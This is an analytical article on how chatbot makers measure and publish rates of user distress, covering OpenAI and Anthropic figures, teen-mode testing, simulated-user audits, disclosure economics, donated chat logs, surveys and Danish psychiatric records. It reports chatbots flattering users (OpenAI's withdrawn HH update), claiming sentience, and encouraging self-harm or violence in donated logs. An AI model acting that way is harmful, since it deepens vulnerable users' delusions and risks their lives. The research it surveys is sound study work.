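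In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three simulated-user tests, which cover mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. Two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, did not differ significantly from their predecessors.

Anthropic's record in 2026 is similarly uneven. In June, the company found that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some respects at responding to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with the problem by changing Claude.ai's *system prompt*, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. Developers who build their own apps on the same models write their own instructions, so the change doesn't automatically reach their users. In July, Anthropic rated Opus 5 about equal to Opus 4.8 on user well-being. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1, tested in September, gave undesirable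 replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 over several turns. That result covers many kinds of harmful requests, not just those from people in distress.

### The test of ChatGPT for Teens

Outsiders can test a chatbot by writing to it themselves, without seeing anyone's private conversations. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes the largest recent test of this kind on ChatGPT's teen mode, which OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026. The institute, part of Common Sense Media, tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch and rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18.

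After the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer the supposed teenager to crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases that called for it. It did keep some of its advertised protections, such as refusing explicit sexual role-play. In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, Harrison Dupré (2026) quotes Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, who said the new version "isn't actually acting that differently" from the previous one.

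Two weeks before the launch, OpenAI had published a score of 98.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations about self-harm with users under 18. Both results can be correct, because OpenAI's score measures how often replies avoid forbidden content, while the institute checked whether ChatGPT pointed the teenager toward help. A sympathetic reply that never mentions a helpline, a parent or a doctor could pass OpenAI's test and fail the institute's. On 6 August, between some of the institute's early tests and the later ones, OpenAI had also begun replacing ChatGPT's previous model, GPT-5.5 Instant, with newer ones, so any change the institute saw may be due to the new model as well as the teen mode.

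The dispute that followed was about alerts to parents. The institute's testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen teen accounts newly linked to a parent's account, and no parent received an alert. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is.

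OpenAI replied that the tests did not reflect how its protections work. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese report of a Reuters story, a spokesperson said that alerts can take hours to become active after accounts are linked, and that most of the testing may have ended before then. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough and others had not, but that none produced a timely alert.

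The testers' answer weakens OpenAI's explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the number of accounts linked for long enough is unknown. If all 13 accounts had been active, a system that worked more than about 21% of the time would very likely have sent at least one alert. If only four had been active, the system could have worked as often as 53% of the time and still have failed on all four by chance. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing how long activation takes and how often a serious message leads to an alert.

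If the institute is right about account history, the design would produce fewer false alarms but could miss a teenager whose first message about suicide comes during a crisis. Even if it is right, its test would not show how many real teenagers this affects. The institute chose its prompts to look for failures, so its one-in-four figure, like OpenAI's scores, is not a rate for ordinary use. The institute's funders include makers of some of the products it evaluates, though it says it keeps full editorial independence.

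### Audits with simulated users

Other researchers have a language model play the person in distress, so they can repeat the same test on many chatbots. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduced SIM-VAIL, an audit of nine models from five companies. The researchers created 30 simulated users by combining five vulnerabilities, such as mania, with six aims, such as seeking approval for a risky decision. Each simulated user talked to each model three times, for a total of 810 conversations of at most ten turns. Another model rated the replies from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

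The replies became more concerning as conversations went on, especially with users who showed signs of mania or psychosis. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, with Grok the exception. This independently supports the view that replies had improved, including OpenAI's, since GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were among the newest models tested, so the audit doesn't cover models released in 2026.

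"Clinically validated" means that 27 clinicians rated some of the same exchanges, producing 488 ratings. The correlation between a clinician and the software was 0.49, slightly higher than between two clinicians (0.41), so the software predicted one clinician's ratings about as well as another clinician would. Like the 71 to 77% agreement in OpenAI's review, these modest correlations suggest that experts don't share a precise standard for a bad reply.

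The scores also depend on which models run the audit. Anthropic's models played the users and graded the replies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average score, 1.02. When Weilnhammer and colleagues repeated its audit with OpenAI's GPT-5 in both roles, Claude's average rose to 1.9. They argue that this rules out favoritism because the next-best model had scored 3.02. However, that score came from the audit run by Anthropic's models. A fair comparison would have GPT-5 audit all nine chatbots.

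A test's result can also depend on when it stops. For *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. When the user first mentioned suicidal thoughts, the chatbots recommended outside help in their first reply 99.7% of the time. A test that ended there would show almost no room for improvement. The scripted user then refused the help up to ten times. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped recommending it after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash almost never stopped.

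In all five cases where Nepal and colleagues could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped recommending help after fewer refusals from the user. In OpenAI's two model lines, the number of refusals it took fell by about half. This isn't necessarily a decline in quality. The Claude models rarely repeated the recommendation, but nearly every reply included a question about the user's safety, whereas Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help and seldom included such a question once the user had changed the subject. Nobody has yet tested which approach makes a person more likely to seek help. A company can therefore raise its score with either approach without knowing whether its users are better off.

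Tests with simulated users have limits that running more conversations wouldn't fix. Weilnhammer and colleagues instructed their simulated users to draw out unsafe replies and gave each of the 30 types equal weight, although real users are not evenly divided among them. Their average therefore doesn't estimate how often a chatbot responds badly in real use. Both teams also tested the underlying models without the instructions, memory and safety features of the consumer apps. A failure in the audit might not occur in ChatGPT, and the app's memory of months of conversations might cause failures that a ten-turn test would miss.

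Clinicians found most of the SIM-VAIL exchanges plausible, but this does not show that the simulated users represent the range of real patients. A simulated user writes what a language model has learned to associate with depression, in the language the researchers chose, and has no reason to hide anything from a parent or a doctor. There is also no one to follow up afterwards, so a simulation cannot show whether a real woman who received an excellent reply would close the app and ring her sister.

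## What companies publish, what they withhold and why

OpenAI and Anthropic are the only large chatbot makers known to have published rates of emotional or distressed conversation among real users. The table is current as of late 2026. "None known" means that no figure is widely known, though one could exist in a document that few people have read.

| Company | Rates among real users | Replies to users in distress | Method | Updated rates |
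|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Three weekly rates (October 2025) | Test scores, and relative changes in production traffic | Short description | None known |
| Anthropic | 2.9% of conversations emotional (June 2025), severe vulnerability in 1 in 300 (2026) | Test scores | Detailed, with prompts for the 2026 study | Only for conversations that users rated |
| Google, Meta, Microsoft, Character.AI, xAI | None known | None known | None known | None known |

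Anthropic's 2.9% figure comes from a study of about 4.5 million conversations with Claude. The company used its Clio tool to find those in which people wanted personal advice, coaching, counseling, companionship or romantic role-play, and identified about 131,000. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. The 2.9% measures subject matter, so it includes people who are not in distress, such as a woman asking how to word an apology to her sister. The later figure of 1 in 300, from Sharma and colleagues, covers only severely vulnerable users. The drop from 2.9% to 0.33% results from this change of definition, so it can't show whether Claude's users are better off.

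Some companies in the last row publish related statistics. Meta has for years estimated how often people see posts about suicide and self-injury on Facebook and Instagram, so it has experience measuring rare and sensitive content. Microsoft published a study of 37.5 million Copilot conversations in December 2025, sorted by topic, device and time of day. xAI's 2025 model cards include test scores for sycophancy. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in November 2025. It cited news reports and questions from regulators, but did not say how many of its teenage users were in distress.

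### The report on teenagers

OpenAI published its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT on 7 October 2026, the same day the Youth AI Safety Institute published its critical test of ChatGPT for Teens. The report is a blog post titled *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*, and its four headings cover early results, a college planner, work with Boston Children's Hospital, and flashcards and quizzes. The main figures are that teenagers use ChatGPT for an average of under 15 minutes a day and that fewer than 2% use it for over three hours straight. Neither the headings nor the Reuters story carried by Geo News includes any rate of distress.

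The average can be low even if a few teenagers use ChatGPT very heavily. If 2% of teenagers spent three hours a day with it and the other 98% spent ten minutes, the average would be 13.4 minutes. The Reuters story also doesn't give the period for the 2% figure. The share of teenagers who have a three-hour session on a given day could be much smaller than the share who have one at least once in a month.

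OpenAI also reported that in nearly half of the teenage conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. Reuters mentions no comparison with similar conversations that had no reminder. If, for example, users would have paused or ended 40% of these long chats in that time without a reminder, the reminder made a difference in fewer than one chat in ten.

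An earlier figure has a similar weakness. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), published in July, says that nearly 9 in 10 teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. That count includes a boy who does his homework with ChatGPT on Monday and writes to it about hurting himself on Thursday, so it doesn't show how many teenagers also use ChatGPT when they are in distress.

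OpenAI could publish more about teenagers without collecting more data. It sends alerts to parents, so it presumably knows how many it sends and how long they take. *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* (Torney and Radesky) lists four things OpenAI had not disclosed when the teen mode launched: how many parents and teenagers have linked their accounts, how long notifications take to arrive, how often the system fails to send one, and how well it detects teenagers who are logged out or gave a false age. The first two are simple to measure. The third requires people to look for cases the software missed, and the fourth is harder still because OpenAI would need another way to find out users' real ages.

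### Reasons to report a low figure

Lawsuits are the most obvious reason. OpenAI faced five wrongful death suits by November 2025, according to a New York Times investigation that Khaleej Times reprinted. In August 2026, ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) still described "a string of lawsuits". That month, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children, Geo News reports.

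A prevalence figure can help either side in a lawsuit over harm to a user. The company's lawyers can cite 0.15% as proof that the problem is rare, while the plaintiffs' lawyers can cite 1.2 million people as proof that the company knew suicidal users were talking to its product every week and that the product had to be safe for them. The plaintiffs' lawyers would still have to show that the chatbot harmed their client, but evidence of what a company knew can matter a great deal to a jury. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI and tested its technology on questions about suicidal thoughts before ChatGPT existed, told the Times that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

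A high figure also strengthens the case for regulation and may worry investors, from whom OpenAI needs very large sums. Engagement also matters commercially, but its effect is less direct. If every user in OpenAI's emotional attachment group left, ChatGPT would lose only 0.15% of its weekly users. But the warmth and flattery that some of those people become attached to also bring many ordinary users back. In October 2025, the month OpenAI published its percentages, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Evidence that ties the distress to features users like is a greater threat to a company in that position than the count itself.

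#### Tumbler Ridge

Knowing about a danger may also oblige a company to act on it. In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged an account for content about violence, and the company banned it. The Wall Street Journal later reported that about a dozen employees had debated the case and that some wanted to tell the Canadian police. OpenAI decided the account did not meet its threshold for contacting the authorities, which was a credible and imminent plan. In February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI then changed its rules and said it would have reported the account under the new ones. The family of a wounded girl sued the company over what it had known.

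The case concerns violence against others, and the flag doesn't show that ChatGPT caused anything. But the case does show how a record of a warning can harm a company. OpenAI staff knew about the account for months before the shooting and told no one outside the company. If OpenAI had never looked, the public would have learned only about the shooting and the chatbot account.

A company can rate a sample of conversations with the names removed, as Anthropic does with Clio, and estimate how many users are in danger without learning who they are. This anonymity may limit its duty to intervene, though a grieving family could still ask why a company able to count such people did not try to reach them. Anonymity also makes the figure harder to check, because nobody can go back to the people counted.

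A company can get a low figure without falsifying anything. It can count only explicit statements, set a high threshold, examine single messages without their context, or report a share of messages rather than of users. OpenAI's post has some signs of a preference for low figures, since it gave percentages without head counts and called the conversations "extremely rare". But OpenAI could have published only the message shares. It also published the user shares, which are three to seven times as large and made the headlines.

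### Reasons to report a high figure

Figures on user distress can also help a company justify things it wants to do. OpenAI estimates users' ages from their behavior and, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), automatically moves anyone it thinks is under 18 into the teen version. It also searches conversations for signs of self-harm. Many adults dislike both practices, but OpenAI can defend them more easily by citing a figure of 1.2 million people with possible suicide plans.

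Publishing a worrying number can make a company look responsible, too. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, though critical of the company, says it is "good that OpenAI published this research". A company that expects its detection to become more precise could also benefit from a high first figure, because removing false alarms later would look like a fall in distress.

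The most ordinary reason for a high figure is that safety teams prefer false alarms to missed cases. If a team thinks missing a person in danger is 99 times as bad as showing someone a helpline they don't need, it should flag any message with at least a 1% chance of coming from someone in danger. At 1%, the expected harm is the same whether or not the team flags the message (0.01 × 99 = 0.99 × 1). If the flagged messages have an average chance of 10%, nine out of ten flags are wrong, and a count of flags could be far too high.

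After Tumbler Ridge, companies have more reason to flag broadly, so their internal counts of dangerous conversations could rise even if what users write doesn't change. But a flag that leads to a police visit rather than a helpline banner can frighten or endanger someone who is already paranoid. A company might therefore use several thresholds, and readers would need to know which one produced the published figure.

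### Reasons not to measure at all

A company that measures user distress creates documents that a court can order it to hand over, and the company has to decide what to do about its findings. If it measures nothing, it can say it had no evidence of a problem. This defense is weak when the problem was easy to foresee, but the company is probably still better off than if it had an internal chart showing the problem growing.

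Publishing first also brings bad publicity. OpenAI's post led to headlines such as Windows Central's, about a "staggering mental health crisis" at OpenAI. Companies that had published nothing got no such headlines, although some of their users must also be suicidal or psychotic.

Companies also have respectable reasons for not publishing these figures. Searching private conversations for signs of psychosis means inferring something about people's health that they may not have told their families. A small company may not be able to afford reviewers. And a company that lets others download its models can't see the conversations people have with those copies.

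### Why silence should be bad news, and why it often isn't

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out an argument that implies companies in this position should publish anyway. It applies best to a figure that everyone wants to be low, such as the rate of undesired responses.

Suppose ten companies give undesired responses to between 1% and 10% of distressed users' messages, each at a different whole-number rate. Customers know this range but not which company has which rate. If no company publishes, customers assume the average, 5.5%, for all of them. The companies with rates of 1 to 5% gain by publishing, so they do. Customers now know that the remaining companies have rates between 6 and 10%, an average of 8%, so the companies at 6 and 7% publish as well. That raises the average among the rest to 9%, so the company at 8% publishes, and then the one at 9%. The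 company at 10% has nothing to gain by publishing, but customers can work out its rate because it is the only one that hasn't. Economists call this *unraveling*.

If this happened with chatbots, no disclosure law would be needed. But it requires customers to believe what companies publish, to know when a company is withholding a figure, and to treat that as a bad sign. Publishing also has to be cheap. The table shows what happens when one of these conditions fails, in a simple model of many companies with rates spread evenly from 0 to 100.

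| Condition that fails | Who stays silent |
|---|---|
| None | Only the very worst company |
| Publishing costs as much as having a rate 10 points higher | The worst 20% |
| Customers think half of all companies have never measured their rate | The worst 41% of those that have measured it |
| Only one customer in five reads anything into silence | The worst 44% |

The last row is the easiest to work out. Let *t* be the rate at which a company gains as much from silence as from publishing. If it stays silent, one fifth of customers assume that it has the average rate of the silent companies, which is halfway between *t* and 100. The other four fifths don't notice the silence and assume 50. So:

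t = 0.2 × (t + 100)/2 + 0.8 × 50

This gives a *t* of about 56, and every company with a higher rate keeps quiet.

The third row partly explains why a company might prefer not to measure. Ronald Dye, an accounting researcher, showed in 1985 that a company can hide bad news by staying silent when other companies are silent because they have no news. In the example, customers assume a rate of about 59 for a silent company, which is only slightly worse than average. Each company that really hasn't measured its rate makes it easier for those with bad results to stay silent. In 2025 and 2026, nobody outside Google or Meta could tell whether the company hadn't measured its rate or had measured it and disliked the result.

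Experiments suggest that people aren't suspicious enough when information is withheld. Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin had volunteers play a game in which one player knew a number and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing, and the other had to guess it. Players tended to withhold unfavorable numbers, and the guessers didn't suspect this enough. Alan Mathios found something similar in American supermarkets. Before the law required nutrition labels, low-fat salad dressings generally carried them and many fatty ones did not. When labels became compulsory, the fattiest dressings lost sales, so some shoppers had evidently not guessed how fatty the unlabeled ones were.

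Chatbot users have shown little sign of reacting even to the statistics companies publish. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users when OpenAI released its percentages, and OpenAI put the number at 1.2 billion a year later. It might have grown faster without the bad publicity, but users did not visibly leave for a competitor in large numbers. Most people choose a chatbot because it is useful or already on their phone, and few expect to become psychotic themselves.

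#### Claims that nobody can check

The argument fails more completely when customers can't verify the figures. Suppose 0.3% of one company's users are suicidal and its software detects a quarter of them, while 0.1% of another's are suicidal and its software detects 90%. Leaving false alarms aside, the first company reports 0.075% and the second 0.09%. Both are honest, but the second looks slightly worse because its software detects a larger share of cases, even though its users are a third as likely to be suicidal.

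Customers who understand this should give such figures little weight, so a company with a low rate gains little by publishing it. Fines for lying would not be enough, because neither company lied. An outsider would have to check the definitions and error rates as well as the result.

A low prevalence of distress also isn't clearly good news. People may tell a chatbot they trust about suicidal thoughts more often than one that lectures them, and a service for lonely people will have more lonely users than one for programmers. A company's decision not to publish prevalence is therefore weak evidence that its product is bad. Grossman and Milgrom's argument applies best to the rate of undesired responses in production traffic, which no company in the first table is known to have published. OpenAI must have had an estimate of this rate in October 2025, since it calculated a 65% reduction from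 it.

### What the companies did

The Times investigation is the best evidence of how OpenAI came to measure distress. It is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously because they feared for their jobs, so the sources had opposing interests.

OpenAI measured engagement long before it measured distress. In early 2023 it hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. In April 2025 it tested several versions of an update on real users. People preferred the replies from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily when using it. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH flattered users too much. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, but OpenAI had no finished test that could have supported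 the team's view. OpenAI released HH anyway and withdrew it within days, after users complained.

OpenAI's investigators were not yet searching for signs of distress among users that spring. The law required them to look for child exploitation material, but no comparable law required anyone to count suicidal users.

OpenAI seems more likely to have given user distress a low priority than to have deliberately avoided measuring it. In the Times account, no employee describes a manager who refused to measure distress because of lawsuits, and the first strange emails from users reached Sam Altman only in March 2025. Ignorance doesn't fully explain the lack of measurement, though, because OpenAI's study with MIT had already produced software for detecting emotional conversations, and its findings about heavy users came out that same month. The researchers suggested reminding people to take breaks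 during very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study too small and not rigorous enough, according to a copy of the Times article on the MIT Media Lab's website, and the suggestion was not taken up until months later. Either way, OpenAI has published no rate of user distress for the spring of 2025.

According to the Times, OpenAI's safety team produced the October figures from a statistical sample of conversations after the release of GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 flattered users less and pushed back more against delusions than the versions it replaced. If the older versions drew more people into delusions, the 0.07% figure would understate the rate in the months that led to many of the complaints and lawsuits. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. Because these are only the cases reporters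 happened to find, they can't be used to estimate the earlier rate.

Clinicians told the Times that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5 to 15% of the population is prone to delusional thinking. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's 0.07%, which estimates how many people showed signs of illness in a given week, since a person can be prone to delusions without having one that week. The clinicians' figure is a better guide to how many people a flattering chatbot might put at risk.

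#### The review team

Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that reviews ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones among millions. One reviewer, whom the story calls Sarah, used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living.

A backlog like this is bad for users who need help quickly, but it doesn't by itself make a percentage wrong. A team that can't read every flagged conversation could still check a random thousand and estimate how many were flagged correctly. If the team instead spends all its time on the most alarming conversations, it will learn little about borderline cases and nothing about the people the software never flagged. Whether a prevalence figure is too high or too low depends on those two groups. OpenAI has not said whether this team helped check its percentages.

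#### Results that embarrass the companies

OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported in their system cards that some new models did worse than older ones in conversations about self-harm. Both companies disclosed these results despite the real disadvantage to themselves, which makes it unlikely that the October 2025 figures were invented outright.

But the unfavorable results are mostly scores on the companies' own tests, and a company can improve on a bad score with its next model. An equivalent admission about real conversations would be that a company's model had given, say, 50,000 dangerous replies in the past month to suicidal users, any of whom might sue. Neither company has published such a number.

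Some of OpenAI's other admissions came after outsiders had found the problem. Users had been posting examples of the model's flattery for days before the company conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" in its April 2025 update (quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*). After the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. OpenAI deserves more credit for publishing the October percentages, because no outsider could have found them.

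#### Adler's case for a schedule

The day after OpenAI's post, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler argued in a New York Times essay that the company should report its mental health figures regularly. Adler, who has publicly warned that AI companies are moving too fast, pointed out that the post included no earlier figures for comparison. Social media companies such as Meta, YouTube and Reddit already publish regular reports on harmful content.

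Adler had recently analyzed the ChatGPT conversations of Allan Brooks, a Canadian with no history of mental illness who spent about three weeks in a paranoid delusion before another chatbot helped him out of it (Fortune, 2025). Adler ran software that OpenAI and MIT had made public on a sample of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, and it classified more than 85% of them as unwavering agreement. This suggests that OpenAI could have found some such conversations months earlier with tools it already had, though one case can't show how common they were.

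A fixed schedule would stop a company from choosing when to publish. Suppose the weekly rate of suicidal planning varies at random between 0.10% and 0.20%, and a company measures it every quarter but publishes only the year's lowest result. It will publish 0.12% on average, when the true average is 0.15%, though each published figure is correct. Platformer hoped for new data from OpenAI within six months to a year. More than a year later, none seems to have appeared, and readers can't tell whether OpenAI stopped measuring, found something it disliked or had other priorities.

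OpenAI can produce regular figures when it wants to. Its *Signals* reports track how people use ChatGPT over time and include a monthly chart of the share of messages from each age group, going back to July 2024. Distress is harder to measure than age because people have to check the software's results, but a quarterly estimate from a sample would take much less work than reading everything the software flags.

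A reporting schedule would not stop a company from changing its definition of harm or distress between reports. To keep the figures comparable, the company would have to run the new software on a sample of old conversations and publish both the old and new results. This would require it to keep some of its users' most private messages for longer, including some they may have wanted to delete.

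## What outsiders can check without the companies' data

Researchers who can't see a company's data can still learn about its users from donated conversations, surveys, psychiatric records and court files. To test a figure such as OpenAI's 0.15% for suicidal planning, they need a source that includes users who aren't in distress as well as those who are, because the figure is a percentage of users. The source also has to count roughly the same thing over the same period. Scripted tests like those of Nepal and colleagues don't need company data either, but they examine only a chatbot's replies, so they can't show how many real users are in distress.

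### Donated conversations

In *data donation*, users give researchers their own chat histories. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the histories of 19 people who had reportedly suffered psychological harm from using a chatbot. The Stanford-led team found some through an online survey and others through the Human Line Project, a nonprofit for people whom AI has harmed emotionally. One of the 19 died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

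The histories contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. The researchers read samples and drew up 28 codes, each describing something that a user or a chatbot might write. One code applies when a user treats the chatbot as a person, and another when the chatbot claims to have feelings. A Gemini model then read every message along with the three before it and scored how well it fitted each code from 0 to 10. Most codes required a score of at least 7, but those about self-harm and violence required at least 9, to reduce false alarms.

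| What Moore and colleagues counted | Result |
|---|---|
| User messages that showed delusional thinking | 15.5% |
| Chatbot messages that presented the chatbot as sentient | 21.2% |
| Chatbot messages that ascribed grand significance to the user or the conversation | 37.5% |
| User messages that expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm | 69 messages |
| How often the chatbot then discouraged self-harm or pointed to help | 56.4% |
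| How often the chatbot then encouraged or facilitated self-harm | 9.9% |

Users also wrote 82 messages about violence toward others, and the chatbot encouraged them in a third of these cases. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations went on for more than twice as long as after other messages. This correlation doesn't show that the chatbot's romantic messages kept people talking, since someone in love with a chatbot would probably write to it more anyway.

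Moore and colleagues reported far more about their software's accuracy than OpenAI did about its own. On 560 messages that people also labeled, the software's agreement with the majority view, corrected for chance, was 0.57, compared with 0.61 among the people themselves. For one code, about chatbots that exaggerate their abilities, the software's agreement was only 0.08, barely better than guessing. Two researchers read every message the software had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts. They did not search the remaining messages for cases the software had missed, so the true counts may be higher.

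#### Why the study can't give a prevalence

The researchers chose these people because a chatbot had apparently harmed them, and they left out chat histories that showed no sign of delusions. The sample therefore can't be used to estimate how many such people there are.

The message rates aren't comparable with OpenAI's either. The 69 messages about suicide or self-harm are 0.018% of all the messages in the study, or about 0.035% of the users' own messages if users wrote half of the total. OpenAI estimated 0.05% for ChatGPT as a whole. The lower rate doesn't show that people in a delusional spiral think about suicide less than the average user does. Moore and colleagues counted only explicit statements and set a strict threshold, while OpenAI included implicit signs. The 19 histories also average more than 20,000 messages each, many of them about other things, such as faster-than-light travel,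 which lowers the percentage.

*We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that the Human Line Project has a larger collection, with almost 450 stories of delusional spirals from 31 countries. If the stories are accurate, they set a minimum for the number of people affected, but it is too low to test the companies' statistics. OpenAI's 0.07% implies about 560,000 users with signs of psychosis or mania in one week, more than a thousand times as many. The project also collects cases of apparent harm rather than distress.

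Etienne Brisson, the project's founder, estimates that only about 5% of the conversations that ended in delusion or psychosis began with someone seeking therapy. If that is typical, a company that looked for delusions only in conversations about mental health would miss most of them.

A company could use donated histories to test its classifier's sensitivity, which is one factor in its figure. With the donors' consent, OpenAI could run its software on the histories of people known to have had delusions and publish how many it flagged. If it flagged all 19, its sensitivity for users like these would be at least 85%, at 95% confidence. But these are extreme cases, with thousands of messages the software could detect, so it might still miss a user who sends only five strange messages. A poor result would be more informative, because software that missed several of these 19 would surely miss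 many milder cases.

### Surveys

A survey of the general population includes people who are well, so researchers can use it to estimate what share of people are affected. But most surveys measure the use of chatbots for support, which is much more common than the conditions OpenAI counted.

Researchers at RAND and elsewhere have surveyed Americans aged 12 to 21 twice. In the first survey, 13.1% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, according to *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025). *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* reported a share of 19.2% a year later, but the wording of the questions had changed slightly, so part of the rise may not be real. The second survey asked about advice "when feeling sad, angry, nervous, or stressed", which includes everyday worries such as being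 nervous about a driving test.

Of the 1,727 young people invited to the second survey, 1,009 took part. If none of the others had ever asked a chatbot for such advice, the true share would be about 11%, and if all of them had, it would be about 53%. Neither extreme is plausible, but a survey's usual margin of error does not account for people who don't respond. The survey's estimate could be too low if people in a crisis were less likely to fill in the questionnaire, or too high if people who like chatbots were more likely to.

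Estimates for adults vary even more. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* lists surveys of American adults in which 24%, 35% and 47% had used AI for mental health, and cites a review that found estimates from 3% to 70%. Some of this spread comes from whom researchers asked and when. In early 2024, only 5% of 428 American students said they had sought mental health support from a chatbot, while 40% of the psychology students recruited for the later study had some experience of doing so.

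Professionals can report on their patients, but the resulting percentages are shares of professionals, not patients. In a survey described by Scientific American, 35% of more than 1,200 psychologists had patients who used AI as an extra therapist. A psychologist with 40 patients counts toward the 35% even if only one of them uses AI this way, so the share of patients could be far smaller.

#### People with suicidal thoughts

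A few studies cover people more like the group in OpenAI's figure. Neuroscience News reports on a study of 675 students at two American institutions, 18% of whom had used AI for mental health. Suicidal students were roughly twice as likely to have done so. If this holds elsewhere, a company should expect suicidal people to make up a larger share of the users who confide in its chatbot than of the general population.

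However, in *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026) questioned 58 people with significant depression or anxiety and found they were less inclined to seek help for suicidal thoughts from a chatbot than from friends and family or from professionals. Both results can be true, since a suicidal student may be twice as likely as other students to consult ChatGPT and still prefer to talk to friends or family.

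Heo and colleagues measured intentions, however, and people may act differently late at night when nobody else is awake. The survey *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* also included hypothetical questions about how people would view seeking help from AI if they had suicidal thoughts. The answers don't show how many people tell a chatbot about such thoughts in a given week.

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health concerns. Participants had to have used AI for emotional support. Most were already receiving clinical care, and the most common reason they gave for turning to AI was that they did not want to burden other people. Participants who had thought about suicide in the past year reported more reliance on AI, and more AI behavior that could facilitate harm, than those who had not.

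Everyone in the survey had used AI for support, so the survey can't show what share of users do. But it suggests that companies' figures may be too low. The more severe a participant's condition, the less they wanted the chatbot to escalate a crisis. If people in the most danger avoid the words that trigger an escalation, companies will undercount them.

#### What a survey would need to test the 0.15%

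A survey could ask a random sample of ChatGPT users whether they had told the chatbot during the past week about a plan to end their life. If OpenAI's figure of 0.15% is right, a sample of 1,009 users would contain one or two such people. Estimating that share to within 0.03 percentage points would take a sample of about 64,000 users.

Even that would not be enough if people answered carelessly. Suppose one respondent in 200 ticked "yes" by mistake. The result would be about 0.65%, more than four times the true figure. Classifiers have the same problem with rare conditions. Shame would lower the result instead. In the second youth survey, 63.3% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told no one, and some people may have hidden it from the researchers as well.

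### Psychiatric records

Clinicians can examine patients, but companies can't. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, and his colleagues searched 10.7 million notes on 53,974 patients who had been in contact with one region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. They searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variant spellings, and found 181 matching notes about 126 patients.

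Two of the researchers read these notes independently. They judged that 38 patients had potentially been harmed by using a chatbot. Delusions were the most common problem (11 patients), followed by suicidality or self-harm (6) and eating disorders (5). Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as for company when they were lonely.

The 38 patients are 0.07% of the total, the same percentage that OpenAI gave for signs of psychosis or mania. The match is a coincidence, because the Danish percentage is a share of psychiatric patients over nearly three years and covers possible harm of any kind. Those among the 38 who had delusions are 0.02% of the total.

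Most of the errors in such a search make the count too low. The Danish clinicians did not routinely ask about chatbots, so the search would miss a patient who talked to ChatGPT every night but never mentioned it. It would also miss anyone who became ill but never saw a psychiatrist. Østergaard calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg" in NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns*.

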